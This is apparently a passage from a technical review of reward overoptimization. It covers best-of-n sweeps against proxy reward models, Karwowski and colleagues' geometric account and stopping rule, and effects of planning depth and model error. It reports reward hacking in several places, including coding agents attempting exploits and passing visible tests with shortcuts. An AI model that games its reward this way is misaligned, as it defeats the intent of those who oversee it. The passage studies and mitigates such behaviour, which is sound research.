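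The real data may decline more gently because the curve averages over many prompts, which could have different exploits and turning points. Results for single prompts are much more irregular. In one example from the paper, the question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" As n increases, the proxy reward never falls, but the gold score drops and then recovers. At n = 10, the proxy picks the traditional answer, "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it picks an answer about a tornado, which scores −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picks one about a pothole, which scores 0.55.

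Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn, for instance, that longer answers are better, because this was true of all the answers it was trained on, and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. If so, a proxy trained on more data should tolerate more optimization. Consistent with this, training on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. But no simple formula could describe how a and b changed with the amount of data.

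### How much data trained the proxy

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) took up that unfinished part by asking how far it is worth optimizing a proxy learned from M comparisons.

Their theory begins with an idealized world in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes some fraction f of the responses relevant. Someone compares M pairs of responses, and an agent uses the results to choose a response, with its KL from the base limited to K. The agent's average gain over the base is then at most

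σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2fM)}).

The first of two limits applies even to an agent that knows every true reward, because a small KL allows only a small shift towards the best responses. In the rare-exploit example, best-of-70 on ordinary outputs gains 2.38, and the limit at its KL of 3.26 nats is √(2 × 3.26), or about 2.55.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2fM are relevant to a given prompt. The agent has no information about the rest, so choosing among them gives only an average result. At best, it can find the top compared response, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows only as √(2 ln m).

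The useful amount of optimization depends on the comparison data. While K is small, allowing more KL lets the agent make better use of the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds roughly ln(fM), the agent has used up that information and has nothing reliable to guide further optimization. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n corresponds to about ten times as many samples. The gain grows even more slowly, as the square root of ln M, so doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power.

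To test this on language models, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For evaluation, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, estimated the gold reward with the pool formula from *WebGPT*, and recorded the highest average gain at any n up to 8,192.

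For the 0.6-billion proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Extra comparisons therefore bring sharply diminishing returns. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0%, which is not meaningfully different from 99.2%. However, √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies by a statistically significant margin. The trend also held with noisy labels, in a test where about a third of the comparisons came out differently from the noiseless ones.

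Changing the amount of data also changed the number of training updates. Each update used 600 comparisons and each proxy saw its data once, so the smallest dataset gave a proxy one update and the largest gave it 500. The smallest dataset also covered only two prompts. Gao and colleagues had tested the effect of updates in their own setup. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times didn't raise the gold score at all, while using 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. This suggests that data is the main factor, but the result comes from a different generation of models.

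Aouad and colleagues' results are about the height of the peak in gold reward. They plot complete curves for some proxies but give no figures for how far gold reward falls after the peak or how the n at the peak changes with M. Their scaling law therefore can't show whether true reward declines or levels off. The points at the far right of such curves would also be noisy, because when n equals the pool size of 8,192, each prompt contributes exactly one response.

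In their theory, true reward levels off. The proof that the gain is achievable uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. This proxy is imperfect but never overconfident, because the average proxy reward of whatever the agent selects equals its average true reward. Allowing more KL therefore can't reduce true reward. Too little data limits the gain, but true reward falls only if the proxy is also overconfident about some of the outputs it ranks highest. The exploit in the worked example is an extreme case of such overconfidence.

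### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model has errors of its own. In the riddle, for example, the gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge. A proxy trained on a gold model's labels may learn the same errors, and an answer that both models overrate looks like a success.

In the worked example, suppose the gold model shared the proxy's error and scored the exploit 4 instead of −3. The measured curve would then reach 3.72 at n = 1,000 and keep rising, although the true reward at that n is −0.71. The experimenter would conclude that this proxy is safe to optimize.

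Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their synthetic setup might not carry over to real use because reward models correlate substantially with one another. Their gold model and proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model and Qwen-based proxies, which may share fewer errors because they come from different model families, but the proxies were still trained on the gold model's judgements.

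For *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues replaced the gold model with a second reward model trained on separate human data. It predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but they expected it to become too optimistic at much larger n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too.

Even perfect agreement with human labels would leave a gap between what people approve of and what they want. Gao and colleagues call this gap the main limitation of their work and mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. For language models, the closest equivalent to a gridworld's coded true reward is a task whose answers a program can check.

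### Sweeps with checkable answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-n on reasoning problems and judged answers only by whether they were correct. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers, and an off-the-shelf reward model was the proxy. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512, the largest they tried.

| Problem set | Best accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
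|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Accuracy falls on all three, and almost to zero on BBH-Hard. So the decline that Gao and colleagues saw is not just a by-product of using a gold model. It can also begin well within ordinary budgets, since 512 samples amount to only about 5.2 nats.

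Yu and colleagues also tested whether unusual answers cause the decline. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowered an answer's score when the prediction was poor. On GSM8K, the combined score reached 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BBH-Hard, it fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, a smaller drop than before but still large. Unusual answers seem to account for much of the decline, though not necessarily all of it.

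*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) examines why some curves fall and others don't. It models best-of-n as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At very large n, accuracy depends instead on whether correct or incorrect answers produce the more extreme scores. A proxy can be good at the first kind of comparison and bad at the second, in which case accuracy rises and then falls. The other combinations give steady improvement, steady decline, or a fall followed by a recovery.

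If both groups have normally distributed scores, the group with the larger standard deviation wins in the end, even if its average is lower. Write μ_c and σ_c for the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of the incorrect answers. When μ_c > μ_w but σ_w > σ_c, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

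n* is a rough estimate of the number of samples at which accuracy peaks, and it is very sensitive to the spread of scores among correct and incorrect answers. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, n* is about 3,000. If it is 1.5, n* is about 7. Two proxies that look equally accurate on typical answers could therefore peak at very different numbers of samples.

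Yano and colleagues tested several reward models on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each pair. As n grew, accuracy kept improving in some cases, levelled off in others and fell in others. Correct answers had the higher average score in about 89% of cases, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This combination makes accuracy rise and then fall.

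They also estimated n* without knowing which answers were correct, by fitting two bell curves to the proxy scores and assuming that the one with the higher mean represented correct answers. Stopping at the estimated n* raised accuracy and saved samples on the problems where ordinary best-of-n declined. On problems where more samples kept helping, stopping early did not raise accuracy. The method also depends on exploits being common enough to affect the fitted spread. In the worked example, a sample of 70 outputs contains no exploit 93% of the time, so the scores at the peak would usually contain no evidence that the next few hundred draws would make the result worse.

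## Varying how closely a simulated agent maximizes its reward

In a small simulated world, an experimenter can adjust how closely the agent maximizes its reward in each decision, from choosing at random to always taking the best action. Best-of-n, by contrast, only selects among finished outputs. Karwowski and colleagues (ICLR 2024) varied this setting in about 1,500 small decision problems. Their study is a good model because a program can calculate the proxy and true rewards exactly in problems this small.

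In an even smaller example, a robot visits the kitchen and the study once per shift and either vacuums or idles in each. Vacuuming the kitchen earns 2 points on both the proxy and the true reward. Vacuuming the study earns 1 point on the proxy but loses 1 point of true reward, because the robot sucks up the owner's papers. Idling earns nothing. The best policy vacuums only the kitchen, for a true reward of 2, while an exact maximizer of the proxy vacuums both rooms, for a true reward of 1.

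### Two softened agents

The sweep used two softened maximizers. The entropy agent maximizes the expected discounted total of

R(s, a) + α H(π(s)),

where R is the proxy reward, H(π(s)) is the entropy of the agent's action probabilities in state s (a measure of how random they are), and α sets the size of the bonus for randomness. The Boltzmann agent instead picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to

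exp(Q*(s, a) / α).

Here Q*(s, a) is the total proxy reward from taking action a now and acting optimally from then on.

For both agents, α is the temperature. Karwowski and colleagues convert it to λ = e^(−α), which ranges from 0 (random) to 1 (exact maximization).

In the two-room example, the agents behave identically, because what the robot does in one room has no effect on the other.

| λ | Vacuums the kitchen | Vacuums the study | Proxy reward | True reward |
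|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 70% | 61% | 2.02 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 84% | 70% | 2.38 | 0.98 |
| 0.55 | 97% | 84% | 2.77 | 1.09 |
| 0.80 | 100% | 99% | 2.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

True reward peaks near λ = 0.55. The kitchen has more points at stake, so the robot's behaviour there settles first. Once it vacuums the kitchen almost every time, stronger optimization mainly makes it vacuum the study more often.

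The Boltzmann and entropy agents can behave differently when early choices affect later ones. The Boltzmann agent rates a path along a cliff edge as if all its later steps will be perfect, even though its randomness may send it over. The entropy agent accounts for its later randomness. In practice, the choice of agent made little difference to how often true reward fell.

For each agent, the sweep used seven values of λ between 0.01 and 0.75 and twenty between 0.8 and 0.99. Using more values near the top makes sense when many choices are close in value. If two actions differ by only 0.1 points, the agent picks the better one 61% of the time at λ = 0.8 and almost always at λ = 0.99, so most of the change happens between those two settings.

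### Proxies at a chosen distance from the true reward

To find out how a proxy's error affects the result, the experimenter needs a series of proxies that range from nearly right to badly wrong. Karwowski and colleagues drew two random rewards for each world, treated one as the true reward and mixed in the other:

R_proxy = (1 − t) R_true + t R_other.

At t = 0, the proxy is the true reward, and at t = 1, it is the other random reward. Each world had ten proxies at different values of t.

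The value of t is a poor measure of error because it depends on the sizes of the two rewards. The angle between the rewards is better. Treat each reward as a vector, a list with one number for every combination of state and action. Then

cos θ = (R_true · R_proxy) / (|R_true| |R_proxy|).

Each of the robot's reward functions can be written as just two numbers, the points for vacuuming the kitchen and the points for vacuuming the study. The true reward is (2, −1) and the proxy is (2, 1), so the angle θ between them has cos θ = 3/5 and is about 53°.

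Before measuring the angle, the experimenter has to remove any part of a reward that cannot affect how policies rank. For example, if the proxy also paid 5 points for entering the kitchen, its raw vector would change but its ranking of policies would not, because the robot enters the kitchen every shift anyway. The experimenter removes such parts by projecting each reward onto the directions in which policies can differ. The resulting angle is one of a family of reward distances that *STARC* (2023) introduced. It is 0° exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically, and 180° when the rankings are reversed.

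Mixing gives a range of angles but not exact ones. To get a proxy at exactly θ, the experimenter can subtract from R_other its component along R_true, rescale the remainder to the length of R_true, and call it R_⊥. The proxy is then

R_proxy = cos θ R_true + sin θ R_⊥.

A drawback is that this proxy may not resemble the two original rewards. For example, it might reward stepping off a cliff even though both of them penalized it. Simple mixing avoids this, because the mixture still penalizes anything that both rewards penalize.

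The angle also doesn't measure which way the proxy errs. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training on a proxy that wrongly gives a mediocre output a low score can improve true reward faster than training on the true reward, which first stalls at the mediocre output.

### The worlds and the size of the drop

The sweep covered four kinds of world:

- **Grids**, up to 14 by 14, in which the agent moves or waits until it reaches one of two corners. In some, a randomly drawn path to the far corner costs nothing to walk along.
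- **Cliff grids**, in which the agent has to reach a corner without falling off the bottom row, and any move next to the cliff may make it slip.
- **Random problems**, with between 2 and 512 states and randomly drawn probabilities of moving between them.
- **Trees**, in which each action leads down one of two branches, and half of the final nodes end the run while the other half lead back to the root.

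Karwowski and colleagues also varied how heavily the agent discounts future rewards and what fraction of reward values they set to zero. The sweep produced 30,400 data points, each a complete curve of true reward against λ for one world, one proxy and one agent. The counts in their results imply 1,520 worlds, each with ten proxies and two agents. Curves from the same world have a lot in common, so the evidence is weaker than 30,400 independent experiments would be.

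To measure how much true reward falls, they rescaled it so that the worst policy in each world scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalized drop is then

drop = (highest true reward at any λ) − (true reward at λ = 1).

A drop of 0.2 means that full optimization leaves the true reward below its peak by a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies. The robot's true reward can range from −1 to 2. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its peak of 1.09 becomes 0.697 and its final value of 1 becomes 0.667, so the drop is 0.03. The preprint by Karwowski and colleagues subtracts the peak from the final value, which makes every drop negative, and an appendix to the final version still does this.

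### What the 19.3% measures

The 19.3% is the share of data points with a drop above zero. Nearly every proxy at a nonzero angle is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but in about four-fifths of the runs, full optimization still gave the highest true reward of the sweep.

Several features of the experiment affected this share:

- **The spread of proxies.** Some of the ten proxies in each world are close to the true reward, and close proxies cause fewer and smaller drops. Leaving them out would have raised the share.
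- **The way rewards were drawn.** In most of the worlds, ordinary states cost between 0 and 1 point and end states pay between 0 and 1, under both of the rewards in the mixture. Both rewards therefore tend to favour finishing quickly, which gives even the worst proxy something in common with the true reward.
- **The mix of worlds.** About half of the points come from grids, a third from random problems and the rest from trees.
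- **The definition of a drop.** Any positive value counts, however small. A curve that dips and then recovers to its earlier peak counts as no drop, while one that falls from the very start does count, although starting from a random policy makes this rare for proxies at less than 90°.

Real designers don't choose rewards at random either. A reader of Karwowski and colleagues' online summary called random rewards "an extremely dubious assumption". A designer might do better than chance by thinking about obvious loopholes, or worse by rewarding something easy to measure and easy to fake. So the 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail, but the result shows that the rise and fall can occur in ordinary decision problems where nobody planted an exploit.

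The drops also seem to have been small on average. In a separate set of random problems, a straight-line fit gives an average drop of about 0.03 for a proxy at right angles to the true reward. The angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the drop. Closer proxies tended to peak at higher λ, but only loosely. The correlation with the number of actions is only −0.06, though Karwowski and colleagues call the effect surprisingly significant. It is statistically clear because the sample is large, but too weak to help predict the result in any one world. The number of states had no detectable effect.

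### Why true reward can turn downwards

Karwowski and colleagues explain the turn geometrically. Their explanation describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summing over time steps t,

where γ is the discount factor. The total expected reward is then a simple weighted sum,

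J = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a), summing over states and actions.

Written this way, every reward is a linear function over the set of possible policies. This set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and each corner is a policy that never randomizes. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

The robot has two rooms and two actions, so its polytope is a square. The axes show how often the robot vacuums the kitchen and the study, each from 0 to 1. The random policy is at the centre, (0.5, 0.5).

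Suppose optimization always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. From the centre, it moves in the direction (2, 1), so kitchen vacuuming increases twice as fast as study vacuuming. True reward rises from 0.5 to 1.25 because the gain in the kitchen outweighs the damage in the study. At (1, 0.75), the path reaches the edge of the square, where the robot already vacuums the kitchen every time. The proxy can now rise only if the robot vacuums the study more, so the path follows the edge to (1, 1), and true reward falls from 1.25 to 1.

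The softened agents in the sweep round off this corner by starting to vacuum the study more before the kitchen is completely settled, so their true reward peaked at 1.09 instead of 1.25. The geometry explains why true reward turns but doesn't give the exact height of the peak for every optimizer.

The next table shows the same calculation for proxies that mix the robot's true reward, (2, −1), with a perpendicular reward, (1, 2). True rewards are on the 0-to-1 scale.

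| t | Angle | Proxy (kitchen, study) | Highest true reward | Final true reward | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18° | (1.75, −0.25) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 34° | (1.60, 0.20) | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 45° | (1.50, 0.50) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 76° | (1.20, 1.40) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Below about 27°, the proxy penalizes vacuuming the study, so even maximizing it exactly gives the highest possible true reward. Just above 27°, the policy that maximizes the proxy switches to vacuuming both rooms, and the final true reward falls from 1 to 0.67. A small change in the proxy can therefore cause a large change in the fully optimized policy, even though the policy changes smoothly as optimization gets stronger.

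The proxy at 76° causes no drop in true reward, although it is the worst of the four. It gives more weight to the study than the kitchen, so the path reaches the study's edge first. From there, the only remaining improvement is in the kitchen, which the owner also wants. True reward rises throughout but never gets very high. A small drop doesn't show that a proxy is good, so a sweep should also report the final true reward.

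In larger polytopes, the path hits one boundary after another and changes direction each time. If it starts in the interior and the proxy is less than 90° from the true reward, true reward rises along the first stretch. After each turn, true reward may start to fall. Karwowski and colleagues proved that each stretch of the steepest path gains no more proxy reward per unit of distance than the one before. Later stretches tend to point further from the proxy's direction, so they are more likely to point away from the true reward too. Karwowski and colleagues therefore expect true reward to be more likely to fall late in optimization than early.

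The paper's small example, with two states and two actions, shows the same switch between corners. One proxy lies halfway between the true reward and a more distant proxy. As the agent optimizes the more distant proxy, true reward rises and then falls. The printed reward values show that the main text swaps the two distances.

### Stopping before the turn

The geometry suggests a rule for stopping in time. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is currently moving. If the true reward is at most θ away from the proxy, it is at most φ + θ away from the direction of movement. As long as that sum is no more than 90°, the movement can't lower true reward. The rule is to stop as soon as φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently when

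[J_proxy(new) − J_proxy(old)] / |η_new − η_old| < sin θ × |R_proxy|.

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved, so the agent should stop once it gains too little for the distance it moves. The length |R_proxy| is measured after the projection described earlier. The paper's pseudocode reverses the loop condition, so implementations should use this inequality instead.

When the robot follows the steepest path, the rule lets it move from the centre to the edge, because φ is 0° on that stretch. Along the edge, φ is 63°. With θ = 53°, φ + θ is 116°, so the robot stops when it reaches the edge, the point where its true reward peaks.

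The rule requires no knowledge of the true reward beyond the bound θ, but the bound has to be correct. If the designer believed the proxy was within 20° of the true reward, the sum along the edge would be only 83°, so the robot would continue to the corner and do as much damage as an agent without the rule.

If the bound is correct, true reward never falls before the stopping point. If the gains per unit of distance keep shrinking, as they do on the steepest path, the stopping point also has the best worst case of any point on the path, across all the true rewards the bound allows.

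Stopping early can also reduce the true reward. Suppose another owner has no papers in the study and badly wants it clean, with a true reward of (2, 11). This reward is also 53° from the proxy, but on the other side. The robot stops at the same place and earns 10.25 points, when carrying on would have earned the maximum of 13. The proxy and the angle are the same for both owners, so the rule can't protect the first without losing points for the second.

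In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule eliminated the drop in every case. The next table shows how much true reward the rule gave up with the Boltzmann agent. The averages and medians for the entropy agent were within about two percentage points of those in the table.

| World | Average loss | Median loss | A quarter of runs lost less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff grids | 43.8% | 42.3% | 12.2% |
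| Grids with a free path | 40.5% | 37.2% | 7.1% |
| Other grids | 31.0% | 21.7% | 3.2% |
| Trees | 21.2% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Random problems | 10.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Across all worlds and both agents, the average loss was about 26%. The rule sometimes beat full optimization, by as much as 62% in one run, and sometimes lost all the true reward. On the three kinds of grid, it reduced true reward in more than three-quarters of runs.

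The rule did poorly on average because most runs had no drop to prevent, and in those runs stopping early could at best make no difference. Among the runs with a drop, a straight-line fit suggests that stopping early helped on average only when the drop exceeded about 0.21, and most drops were much smaller. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule only where avoiding a fall in true reward matters more than performing well.

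A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' blog post guessed that the rule would stop too early to be useful. In the commenter's example, the proxy rewards Mario for moving right in a video game. At first, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit. If the true reward were for falling in, later improving the policy by jumping over the pit would lower it, so a rule that protects every possible true reward would have to stop before the first obstacle. Another commenter replied that the bound on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. The measured losses suggest that both were partly right, with a median close to zero in random problems but about 40% in cliff grids.

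### Whether the angle is the right measure of error

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. If a proxy is always within ε of the true value, then maximizing it loses at most 2ε, because the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best option by at most ε. Proxies that are approximately right everywhere are therefore fairly safe. In the standard cautionary tales, the proxy is reasonable in familiar situations and completely wrong elsewhere. For example, the number of dead snakes turned in for a bounty was a fair measure of pest control until people began farming snakes.

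A co-author replied that such a proxy does have a large angle, because the angle gives equal weight to every state and action, including those that nobody normally visits. The theorem therefore still holds, but a designer who has only seen the proxy work under ordinary behaviour would probably choose too small a bound, and the guarantee would then fail. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulation in which the policy that hacked the proxy stopped cars indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data from ordinary driving would have shown little sign of the problem.

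Later work instead measures the proxy's error on ordinary behaviour and treats everything else as unknown. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under a reference policy, and train the agent to do well under the worst of them. A designer can estimate this correlation more easily than an angle over all states, but the guarantee covers only policies that stay within the reference policy's behaviour. Staying close to familiar behaviour can also rule out genuine improvements. In tests on small gridworlds, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that penalizing departures from a safe policy often failed, whatever the penalty, to rank the intended policy above both the safe policy and the one that hacked the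 reward.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to collect more information about the true reward. The agent would optimize until the rule required it to stop, and the designer would then collect better information, update the proxy and let the agent continue. The designer would have to take extra measurements after a stop, but the agent would no longer have to give up the remaining reward for good. Karwowski and colleagues proved that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward if the proxy's error shrinks to zero, but they did not test it.

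## Varying planning depth and search effort

A planning agent has three settings that are easy to confuse: how many steps ahead it looks (planning depth), how much it values later rewards (the discount factor), and how many plans it examines (the search budget). With a discount factor of γ, a reward of r after t steps is worth γᵗ r to the agent. Raising any of the three can lead the agent to an exploit, but for different reasons.

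### One exploit, three settings

Suppose a robot can take any of four actions at each step and has an exact model of what each action does. One sequence of two actions reaches the intended goal, which gives 5 points on both the proxy and the true reward. One sequence of six actions reaches an exploit, which gives 9 points on the proxy and none on the true reward. The episode ends when the robot reaches either the goal or the exploit.

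An exhaustive planner checks every action sequence up to its planning depth. At depth 0 or 1, it finds no reward. From depth 2 to depth 5, it goes to the intended goal, and from depth 6 onwards it takes the exploit. True reward therefore rises from 0 to 5 at depth 2 and drops back to 0 at depth 6.

A discounting planner with no limit on its horizon compares 5γ² with 9γ⁶. It switches to the exploit just as abruptly, when γ⁴ exceeds 5/9, or γ exceeds about 0.863.

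A random planner draws N six-step plans and follows the best one. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 such plans, of which 256 begin with the route to the intended goal and one is the exploit. The chance that N draws include the exploit is 1 − (4,095/4,096)ᴺ, which reaches one half at about 2,840 draws.

| Plans drawn | Chance of choosing the intended goal | Chance of choosing the exploit | Expected true reward |
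|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.4% | 0.2% | 2.37 |
| 100 | 97.4% | 2.4% | 4.87 |
| 1,000 | 78.3% | 21.7% | 3.92 |
| 2,840 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 2.50 |
| 10,000 | 8.7% | 91.3% | 0.44 |

This is best-of-n with plans as the outputs, so expected true reward declines gradually, as it did with the rare exploit earlier. Because all three planners have the same world and proxy, only the difference in setting determines whether expected true reward falls suddenly or gradually.

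The exhaustive planner switches at depth 6 because the designer put the exploit six steps away, so we can learn little about planners in general from the location of the cliff. The next table shows what happens when the designer puts the exploit at a different distance.

| Exploit | Depth at the switch | γ at the switch | Random plans for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 9 after 6 steps | 6 | 0.863 | 2,840 |
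| Pays 9 after 4 steps | 4 | 0.745 | 177 |
| Pays 9 after 10 steps | 10 | 0.929 | 727,000 |
| Pays 90 after 6 steps | 6 | 0.485 | 2,840 |
| Pays 9 after 6 steps, by any of 64 routes | 6 | 0.863 | 44 |

The effect of changing planning depth depends only on how far away the exploit is. The effect of changing the discount factor also depends on how much reward the exploit gives, and the effect of changing the amount of random search also depends on how many routes lead to it. Results from varying one of these settings therefore can't be treated as results from varying another.

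Researchers often convert a discount factor into an "effective horizon" of 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.863 this gives about 7.3 steps, which is close to six. But the exploit with a reward of 90 is already optimal at γ = 0.485, where the effective horizon is under two steps, because a large enough reward can outweigh any amount of discounting. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that a hard cut-off, unlike a discount factor, guarantees that rewards beyond it have no influence.

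Planning further ahead doesn't guarantee more proxy reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and collects 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and gets −91. Only an agent that looks all the way to the end is certain to do at least as well as every agent that looks less far ahead.

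In real tasks, the exploit may be closer than the intended goal. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of coding agents on very long software projects, reports that attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Several attempts still took more than 30 steps, and none of them earned reward. If the robot's exploit were one step away, no planning depth would be useful, just as no stage was useful in the training of Osei's robot.

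Task length is another variable, separate from planning depth. *SpecBench* found that reward hacking by coding agents grew with the size of the program they had to write, measured in lines of code. A bigger program has more parts that have to work together, so an agent can pass the visible tests with shortcuts for individual features, without looking any further ahead.

### Errors in the reward and errors in the model

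The robot above has a perfect model of its world, and only its reward is wrong. A planner with a learned model can fail because of bad predictions even if its reward is correct. Deeper planning can make either problem worse.

The easiest way to distinguish proxy exploitation from errors in the learned model is to look at the proxy reward the agent actually earns, rather than what it expected to earn. When the two-goal robot switches to the exploit, its proxy reward rises from 5 to 9 while its true reward falls. If the model is at fault instead, the plan also earns less proxy reward than predicted, and both rewards fall. An experimenter who can run the exact simulator should also repeat the sweep with the planner using that simulator instead of the learned model. Any remaining decline in true reward can't come from model errors.

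*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by analogy with Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in the real world. The paper also reaches a similar result to theirs. If the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them correctly or assigns them all the same value.

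Any reversal caused by model exploitation could also be produced by a wrong reward in a perfectly modelled world. The converse is false, because when rewards depend only on which action the agent takes, and not on where it leads, a wrong reward can change the ranking of policies but an error in predicting the next state cannot.

Since exploitability in this strict sense is nearly unavoidable, the paper also asks when large reversals are impossible. Let each step pay between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's worst error, meaning the largest total variation distance between its predicted probabilities for the next state and the real ones. A reversal larger than ε occurs when the model prefers one policy by more than ε while the world prefers the other by more than ε. No such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

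H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps here. To plan ten times as far with the same guarantee, the designer would need a model with about a hundredth of the error.

This is a worst-case result. Some pair of models reaches the limit, but many models with the same δ could support much longer plans. It also assumes that the reward is correct. The two-goal robot has a perfect model, so δ = 0 and its safe horizon is infinite, but it still takes the exploit.

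### Why a shorter horizon can win

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that a planner with a learned model can do better if it discounts future rewards more heavily than its designer does. The discount factor used for planning is a setting of the agent, while the one the designer uses to judge the result stays fixed.

They attribute this to overfitting. At a planning discount of 0, the agent takes the best immediate reward in each state, so (barring ties) only one policy can look optimal, whatever the model predicts. As the discount rises, more policies could look optimal under some model, and all the earlier ones still could. With |S| states and |A| actions, the number eventually reaches at least |A|^(|S|−2). For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. A far-sighted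 planner therefore chooses among more policies, and when data is scarce, one of them is likely to look better than it is.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, they generated 1,000 datasets each of 5, 10, 20 and 50 runs. Each run consisted of ten random actions, so the smallest datasets had 50 observations to cover 20 combinations of state and action. They built a model from each dataset, planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and evaluated every resulting policy in the real problem.

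The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. Even 0.65 corresponds to an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 steps for the true discount. These were small problems with random rewards and little data, so these values won't apply to other environments. But more data favoured a longer horizon in almost all of the individual problems.

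In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied planning depth itself. The task, RockSample, was too large to plan exactly, so the agent used UCT, a method that explores a tree of possible futures by simulating many runs from the current situation. The simulator was accurate, but a limited number of runs gives only a rough picture of a large tree. They tried depths up to 20 with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulated runs per decision. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. Varying depth with a fixed number of runs may therefore show a decline that would start at a greater depth if the agent used more runs.

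Jiang and colleagues also found a way to choose the planning discount without knowing the real problem. They built one model from part of the data, planned with it, and scored the resulting policy in a model built from the rest. This method came close to the best fixed discount at every dataset size. But it can only catch errors in the model, because a flawed reward looks the same in both parts of the data, and a policy that hacks it would pass the test.

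### When more search gives worse decisions

The search method can also cause a decline, even when the reward and the model are both correct. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) presents a family of two-player games in which UCT often chooses worse moves when given more search time. Every position is a win for one of the players. When the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and the critical rate is the probability that each of the other moves loses it.

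For each combination of settings, they generated 500 games and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. They then compared how often UCT chose a correct first move at each budget with how often it did so at ten iterations. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions with every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when each position had many moves and UCT spread its search widely, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

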